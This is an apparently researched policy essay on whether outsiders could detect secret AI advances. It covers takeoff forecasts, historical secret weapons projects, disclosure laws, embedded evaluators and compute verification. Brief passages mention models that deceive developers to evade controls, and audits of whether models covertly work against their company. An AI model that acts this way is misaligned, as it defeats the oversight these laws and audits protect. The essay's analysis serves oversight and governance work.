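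If growth in time horizons sped up as much as the index did, the release lag would hide far more progress. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a fixed period, so a six-month lag that used to hide a factor of 4 would hide a factor of 16.

A week after METR's report, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he now thought it much more likely that AI would soon automate all AI research, and moderately more likely that progress would then accelerate into superintelligence. Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed without running short of compute, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Outsiders could partly track the effective compute in his 2023 model because it depends on chips, but they would have less to track if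 more of the gain came from methods alone.

### Smoke without an alarm

Even a visible signal may not lead people to agree on anything, as Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it.

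Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look at others to decide whether a situation is an emergency while trying to appear calm themselves, so each sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that AGI will have no equivalent. Even people close to a breakthrough often misjudge how near it is, as when Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. He concluded in the essay, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that people who wait for an alarm will act too late to help much in the best case, and in the average case will not act until it is essentially over.

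Results from a test called ARC-AGI-3 offered evidence on this argument in 2026. The test puts a player into small, unfamiliar environments and gives no instructions, so the player has to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which ARC Prize verified. This was about as clear a public signal as a test can give, because the designers had built the test around something people found easy and machines could not do.

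People could still disagree about what the score meant. The 100% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. A score capped at 100% also can't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures, and it can't be converted into months of progress. The score also describes a product already on sale, so the company had seen that ability, or something like it, before anyone outside.

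Experts disagreed in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry" because the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Christiano, whose test defined slow takeoff, told an audience there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones treats such warnings as outliers and notes that even most people who worry about extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

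If events moved as quickly as Christiano now fears, the takeoff would be fast by his own test, because world output has not come close to doubling in the past four years.

The sceptics had public evidence too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's figures on work inside the companies. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two- to four-hour research tasks, whereas METR had been warning since May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

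METR's November update partly supports him. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describes "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities" as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tasks, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised the models fell short on them.

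Part of the disagreement is about which signals count. Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology look to market indicators, while those who expect it to bring unlimited prosperity or ruin listen to people in the industry. In a fast takeoff these groups would get their evidence at different times, since insiders know first and market indicators are near the bottom of the table of signals. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company has released less than OpenAI has, while the alarmed forecasters rely most heavily on Anthropic, whose best evidence is redacted. The two sides might disagree somewhat less if both companies published the same things.

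The year's events support much of Yudkowsky's argument, but not all of it. METR's report worked somewhat like an alarm among specialists. The companies had been describing an acceleration for months, but many forecasters changed their forecasts only after a respected outside group confirmed it, all within about a week. Mowshowitz asked, with some irritation, why they had needed to wait for that. But the people who changed their forecasts were mostly worried already. Mother Jones notes that the report came out in the middle of coverage of the midterm elections. Anthropic had also just had a blockbuster stock-market listing, according to Newsroom America, and its investors presumably did not expect to lose control of the future within a year.

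The smoke experiment is also an imperfect match for the sceptics. The students all saw the same smoke and held back because of one another. Naam disagrees openly and has a specific reason for his view, which more data from inside the companies could prove right or wrong. Some people probably do stay quiet for fear of looking foolish, but the evidence in 2026 was mixed enough for informed people to disagree without that fear.

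### Slow takeoffs that surprise people

It would be too simple to conclude that people get plenty of warning in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one. A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines that AI can fully substitute for people, so that total output is the sum of human output and AI output. AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the economy goes like this:

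| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output roughly doubles between year 1 and year 5, and a little ordinary growth in human output takes it past double. It then doubles again in a single year. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling comes first. But in year 2 AI adds so little that an economist could easily miss it. World growth of 7% in year 3 would be extraordinary, yet people could mistake it for a boom. Three years later, AI produces three times as much as everyone on Earth. Anyone who waited for the growth figures to become unmistakable would have perhaps two years to respond.

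Even people who follow the public trend closely can be surprised by how fast AI improves. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR staff member who was among the people best placed to read that trend, revisits a forecast of how good models would be at software engineering by the end of 2026. When the forecast was made, the best model could manage tasks of about five hours, and the established trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Within a month, the forecast already felt much too conservative to its author. METR added its warning about the 16-hour limit on the day it added Mythos Preview, which suggests that models had made most of a year's expected progress by the spring.

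### Fast takeoffs with a long build-up

A fast takeoff may follow years of visible preparation. In *AI 2027*, the world's AI data centres draw 38 gigawatts in 2026 and OpenBrain's draw 6. Many people protest against AI, invest in it or lose work to it well before Agent-2 exists. The public has warning that AI matters, but not that the important developments will take place within a single year.

Construction can't provide that second warning, because companies would build at about the same rate before a fast takeoff, a slow one, or a long commercial boom that never led to a takeoff. If the build-up is equally likely in all three cases, seeing it shouldn't change their relative odds. The build-up does rule out some other possibilities, such as the industry having lost interest.

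Data centre construction would not necessarily speed up once a fast takeoff began, either. In June 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's methods are improving ten times faster than normal, and its AI systems are making most of the progress. But its compute is still growing at the ordinary rate, because nobody can build data centres ten times faster.

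## How well have governments hidden projects of this size before?

Governments have had more practice than AI companies at hiding large projects. They can bury the cost in a bigger budget and prosecute people who talk. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, which cost about as much as some AI projects do now. By the end of the Second World War it had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In 2024 dollars that is roughly $33 billion, less than the $47 billion that Epoch AI's figures imply for Colossus 2. A fleet of 500,000 H100e, the size of the covert Chinese project in *AI 2040*, would cost about half as much as the bomb if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2:

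500,000 × 0.84 kilowatts = 420 megawatts

0.42 gigawatts × $38 billion per gigawatt ≈ $16 billion

### Keeping the bomb from Congress

The War Department at first paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was moving faster, and they wanted far more money. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they got $800 million into that year's military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only about eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. One senator got a phone call an hour before his briefing telling him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the debates in both chambers and found nobody who had questioned the item. One of the eight apparently told a reporter, who did not write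 about it after the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, said that a good American wouldn't.

By February 1945 the project was too big to escape notice. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary Patterson (1945) warned that members of Congress were growing restless. The project employed 120,000 people and was struggling to recruit more, and members were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the site in Washington State. Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but declined to answer further questions. Congressman Albert Engel was threatening an investigation. Patterson suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

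Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses the history of the Manhattan Project as a warning about AGI. The project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, yet Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. That comparison is fair if it refers to what the project was making. The War Department hid the project's purpose much better than its buildings, and by 1945 Congress knew that a huge secret project existed and roughly what it had cost.

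### How the Soviet Union found out

Shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were starting large efforts to build a fission weapon, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project about a year later.

The physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out the same thing without spies. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. While serving in the war, he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too. The Nuclear Museum dates the letter to 1942.

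Flyorov was right about the journals. The editors of *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, held back papers related to the bomb until 1946, according to APS News (2024). TIME magazine also reported on the gap, saying the journal had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret.

His letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Stalin began only a small programme, in late 1942 or early 1943, which the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes to both intelligence reports and his scientists' urging. Someone could infer from the missing articles that a project existed, but not how to build a bomb.

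According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. Two of them separately handed over the design of the plutonium bomb, so the Soviets could be fairly sure it was not American disinformation. The Soviets copied the design for their first test in 1949. It also helped them because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the poorer Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium. Even without spies, the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years.

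The project had tried hard to stop leaks. Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that its agents investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached people who should not have had it. In 1943 they looked into Southern ministers who had preached about the "devastating energy" in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. If the 1,500 cases happened over about two years among 120,000 workers, the leak rate was:

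1,500 ÷ (120,000 × 24 months) ≈ 0.0005 per person per month

At that rate, a secret team of 200 people would have about a 46% chance of at least one leak in six months. But a leak doesn't always make a project public. The atomic bomb stayed hidden from the public despite more than 1,500 leaks, most of which seem to have been careless remarks. A handful of spies did far more damage than those remarks did.

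### Germ weapons, centrifuges and a mathematical discovery

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned such weapons but set up no inspections. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and medicines while developing weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade.

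Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Moscow in private, and the public heard little until Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States that year and later said it had employed about 30,000 people.

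Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. On 21 September 2009 it disclosed the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly. Their intelligence services already knew about the plant, and Iran probably disclosed it because it had realised this. Commercial satellites had photographed the construction years earlier, but the pictures did not show what the tunnels were for.

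The fourth secret needed almost no equipment. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. This is the idea behind public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ did not make this work public until December 1997.

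| Case | Size | What stayed hidden | From whom | For how long | What ended the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 120,000 workers, $2.2 billion | The purpose and the designs | The public and nearly all of Congress, but not the Soviet Union | About three years | Spies for the Soviet Union; the bombing of Hiroshima for everyone else |
| Biopreparat | About 30,000 staff | The weapons work | Foreign governments and the public | About 16 years from governments, 19 from the public | Defectors |
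| Fordow | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | The plant's purpose | Inspectors and the public | Two or three years | Foreign intelligence |
| Public-key cryptography | Three mathematicians | The discovery | The public | 24 to 27 years | GCHQ's own announcement |

### Testing the pattern

In all three large cases, a rival government knew before the public did. The Soviet Union had about four years' notice of the atomic bomb, and Britain knew about Biopreparat for more than two years before Yeltsin's admission. But a rival may take a long time to find a large project. Biopreparat hid its purpose for 16 years, even though it employed tens of thousands of people, because its buildings had a believable civilian use and no outsider had the right to inspect them. AI data centres have an even more believable civilian use, since most of them do serve customers.

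Insiders exposed the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat. The governments that found Fordow have said little about how they did it.

The evidence that small discoveries stay hidden for decades comes from a single case, and it is weaker than it looks. American academics published their own versions of Ellis's idea in 1976 and of Cocks's method in 1977. For 24 years GCHQ hid that it had been first, but it had the practical method to itself for only about four. A hidden method for training AI would face the same risk of rediscovery, because thousands of researchers elsewhere are looking for better methods.

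South Africa's nuclear weapons programme fits the pattern only partly. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told other governments, and the news became public within weeks, so the public may learn quickly when a rival government gains by telling them. South Africa still went on to build six bombs and dismantle them before its president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed their existence in 1993. Outsiders had suspected the project but had not established what it had produced.

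All of these cases came to light eventually, so they are a biased sample, like the known secrets of AI companies. The bias is probably worse for small discoveries than for large programmes, which leave behind buildings, budgets and thousands of former employees.

Some facts about even a famous project can stay secret for decades. Researchers knew of only three spies at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project laboratory that designed the bomb, until declassified documents revealed a fourth, Oscar Seborer, in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Soviet agents penetrated the project effectively, although the project's security history praised its own security agents.

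A government that uncovers a secret may also keep quiet about it. The FBI learned in the early 1950s that the physicist Theodore Hall had been a spy. According to the US Energy Department's history on OSTI, the government dropped the matter because it did not want to reveal VENONA, its secret programme for decoding Soviet messages, in court. The date on which the public learned of a project is therefore a poor guide to when a rival government did.

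### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Manhattan Project's leaders had to hide that anyone was trying to build a bomb. Leading AI companies announce that they are trying to build AGI, and they can recruit, raise money and build data centres in the open. Because nobody is surprised by this activity, the result is easier to hide.

Flyorov's method would also work less well now. Physicists had published freely until they stopped, so the change stood out. AI companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons, so outsiders can learn very little from one more unpublished method. If many laboratories stopped publishing at once, that would be stronger evidence.

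The Manhattan Project had no customers, whereas AI developers usually release their models. Two experts quoted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Customers' use of a model reveals much of what a company can do, though the company may keep its best model for itself. A project run entirely by a government would not need customers.

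Satellites have made large sites harder to hide. In 1943, Germany and Japan could not photograph the uranium plants in Tennessee from orbit. But a photograph of an AI site reveals less about its purpose than nuclear inspectors can often learn on the ground. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, while training a model leaves no such residue.

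*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, doesn't obviously need a huge industrial effort to purify a rare material. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, since a few countries control the supply, as the Allies once did with uranium ore. The Soviet Union used a stolen design to get by with poorer ore, and a country short of chips might similarly use stolen methods. How much this would help depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from ideas or from scale.

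### Would the US government run such a project?

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, held a three-hour online workshop to forecast whether the US government would lead an advanced AI project (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*). Of the 26 people invited, 11 came. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on American AI policy, with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and leading AI companies.

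The participants imagined that by the end of 2035 someone in the United States had developed an AI system that made research on AI methods ten times faster. They estimated the chance that a government-led project had built the first such system. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. Each person made a forecast alone, saw the others' forecasts and reasons, looked at historical data, discussed the question and forecast again. The organisers averaged the answers without asking for a consensus.

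| Question | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| A government-led project builds the first system | 34% |
| – by leading a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| – by contracting with one private company | 9% |
| – in a government laboratory | 4% |
| – by nationalising a company partway through | 4% |
| – by legally compelling a company | 3% |
| If a government-led project does build it, the military or intelligence agencies control it | 46% |

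On average, the policy experts gave the main question 40% and the professional forecasters gave it 28%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Multiplying the first and last rows gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control, which would be the kind most likely to stay secret. But the workshop didn't ask about secrecy, and a government could run such a project publicly.

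The historical data gave a higher chance of a government-led project than the participants had forecast. The organisers had sorted 35 past American technologies into five groups. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of past AI developments, and weighting the five groups equally gave a 59% chance. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but most changed them only a little. Four thought the government would rather support private companies, and four thought AI might reach the threshold before the government could organise a project. With so few participants and such wide intervals, the result mostly shows that informed people consider a government-led project quite possible but less likely than not.

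The US government became more involved in AI in 2026 but did not start a project of the kind discussed here. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) reports that the force's job is to coordinate, and that the White House had not specified any powers over AI development.

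The main argument for a government project is that private companies can't protect their work from foreign spies. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. They add that American agencies don't spy on American companies, so China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. Their report draws on more than 100 interviews, but readers can't check much of it because many sources are anonymous and some passages are redacted. The Manhattan Project also casts some doubt on their solution, since the Soviet Union obtained the bomb design twice even though the army ran the project.

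One argument against such a project is that governments can keep weapons secret without owning the industries that supply them. Tanks and missiles depend on steel and electricity, which private firms sell to everyone, and the military guards only the last few steps of production. If AI models are a general ingredient like electricity, the government could buy them and keep its own data and applications secret. The argument fails if one model could give its owner a decisive advantage by itself, because the model would then need guarding.

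## Who could find out today without being told?

Satellite images and chip sales show where the computing power is, but not what a known developer has made with it. To learn that before the developer announces it, an outsider needs information from inside the company. In December 2026 that could come from an employee who talks, a report required by law, an assessor working in the company's office, or a spy. A treaty might one day add monitoring equipment in the data centres.

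### Employees

People on a secret project may know about a breakthrough months before anyone else, but the law protects only some of them, and only when they report certain things. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. According to CalMatters (2025), it covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains the model may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group covered and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

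Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a covered employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but the law does not list journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. An employee who knew only that a model could do most of the company's research would have a weak case.

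Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a violation of the law, but secretly training a very capable model is legal. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects its staff if they report suspected securities fraud, such as lying to investors about its models, to a federal agency or a member of Congress.

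Employees may also doubt that legal protection would save their jobs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi discusses three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether OpenAI was right, but thinks the firings could discourage others from talking to outside researchers.

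Even a brave employee might not convince anyone. People in the industry talk about imminent breakthroughs so often that one more post about an intelligence explosion would sound like hype. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company has made a secret breakthrough. If it has, there is a 50% chance that an employee will claim so in public. If it hasn't, there is still a 10% chance that someone will. After hearing the claim, an outsider should put the chance of a real breakthrough at:

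(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

Now suppose the employee brings logs of the model doing the research. Say that such logs would come out 20% of the time if the breakthrough were real, and 0.1% of the time if it weren't:

(0.02 × 0.2) ÷ (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 80%

All the inputs are guesses, but the two answers are far enough apart that a gap would remain even if the inputs were quite wrong. Logs and internal messages are also what a company guards most closely. A company that feared leaks could plant false ones. If false claims became as common as true ones, hearing a claim would not change the odds.

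### Do disclosure laws reach internal models?

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish this report for a model that only its own staff use.

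California law requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a confidential portal for them. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and lets only officials with a specific need see them.

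Companies' risk summaries give only limited warning. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate the time horizon of a company's best model could double between two summaries. A company might also honestly judge that a model speeding up its research poses little catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk excludes lawful federal government activity, which could exempt much of a classified government project. If Byrnes is right that a new method will need far less compute, the decisive training run could fall below the 10²⁶ threshold.

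Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including those that happen during internal use. Most kinds of incident count only if they involve an injury, a death or a catastrophe, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attorney general or the emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, so these reports are one of the few ways lawmakers could learn about an internal model.

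SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't forbid silence. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI took in every 13 minutes, based on its reported third-quarter revenue.

According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the idea behind the law is that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state relies on them to manage and disclose risks, and public bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as a mix of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027, so it can't help anyone find out today.

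The European Union's AI Act is harder to interpret. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. But the Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, then adds that models with systemic risk, which the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to identify, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company that wanted to keep a model secret could argue that it had no duty to notify, and the Commission could argue that it did.

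The US government has no comparable rule. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The access is timed to a release, so a model with no release date would never trigger it. The government has been more forceful with models it already knows about. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days.

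In September, six companies signed a White House accord that covers training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they promised to monitor models' capabilities during training, hire outside auditors and report to an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Duty for a model used only internally | Who would learn |
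|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments, and reports of critical incidents | A state office, and perhaps the legislature, governor or federal government |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | None yet | Nobody yet |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Unclear | Possibly the European Commission |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | None | The federal government, if a release is coming |
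| White House accord | Voluntary | A promise to monitor and audit | The company's auditors and board |

California may go further, with measures that would apply before any release. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include independent testing at every stage of training and development, transparency about automated AI research, and a power to cap that research. A state agency and four outside experts proposed these measures, and the legislature has not passed them.

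### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor can confirm claims that an employee can only assert, but until recently companies often controlled what assessors published. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its results.

Anthropic offered better terms in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share other information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic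 can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Employee-like access is probably the best channel outsiders have. METR researchers inside Anthropic have already used similar access to show that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But this access only reveals what employees know. If a company hid its best system from the risk assessment team, METR's six researchers wouldn't know about it either, though they might still notice that a large share of the chips was busy with something nobody would explain.

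OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the arrangements the company announced on 16 November fall short of that. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Each of the four firms has its own assignment.

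| Assessor | Assignment | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
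| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's restriction matters most for secrecy, because its researchers can study an unreleased model but can't tell the public what they found if OpenAI keeps that model to itself. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

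Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes another barrier. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

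METR's assignment is the most promising for detecting a hidden advance, because a developer's largest training run is a likely place for one. But METR will be looking for misbehaviour, and a model can be far ahead of its public rivals without misbehaving. thezvi welcomes the programme but says that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Access also doesn't guarantee understanding. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days on site investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

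### Rival states

Foreign intelligence agencies can, without permission, recruit a project's staff as informants, break into its computers and intercept its messages. Past secret projects suggest that these agencies often find out well before the public does.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose a theory of deterrence that depends on this kind of knowledge. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, first by using spies and hackers to spoil training runs, then by attacking power and cooling, and finally by bombing the data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction",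 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The theory requires a state to know where its rival's compute is, and for the largest sites it usually would. But the state must also know when to act, which the locations of data centres don't show. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that states lack reliable access to detailed knowledge of one another's computations. They think satellites and spies can reveal a rival's broad activity, such as its investment in chips and power, but are of limited use for checking what the chips compute. The agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result probably used a small fraction of OpenAI's fleet for less than four days. A state that could see every site but not the work inside would have to attack on suspicion or risk waiting too long.

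Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that spies inside a laboratory would supply the missing knowledge, as they did for the Soviet Union in the 1940s. That is plausible for a state with the right spies. But deterrence depends on what the racing state believes, and a government that thought it had found all the spies would not be deterred by them.

### Inspection by agreement

Two governments that wanted more certainty could agree to monitor each other's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that each side has declared its computing truthfully and that it has done no other large-scale computing. Finding hidden sites is part of the second task. At a declared site, inspectors would want to know whether the owner's account of what the chips did is true and complete.

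Inspectors could test whether the account is true by repeating parts of the work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick some intervals at random, start from the copy saved at the beginning, and run the declared code and data on a small group of chips that both sides trust. If the result matches the copy saved at the end, the account of that interval is probably true. If a tenth of the intervals were false, the chance that 30 random checks would include at least one of them is:

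1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The match doesn't have to be exact, because chips don't always reproduce a calculation perfectly. A cheater could try to exploit that tolerance, or write code and data designed to pass the checks.

Inspectors could test whether the account is complete by comparing the declared work with the total the site could have done, which power meters would help them estimate. A site of 100,000 H100e running at 70% of its peak rate for 90 days would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. If the declared work added up to 8 × 10²⁶, inspectors would ask about the other 3 × 10²⁶. The method needs an accurate conversion from power to operations, though, because a 10% error at this site would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which SB 53 starts to apply.

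Network taps would record the traffic between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The most direct method would use security features inside the chips to log what each chip ran. Inspectors would need to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a government might have to replace insecure chips before the other side accepted the logs. Each method is meant to confirm compliance without requiring anyone to hand over the model, its code or its data.

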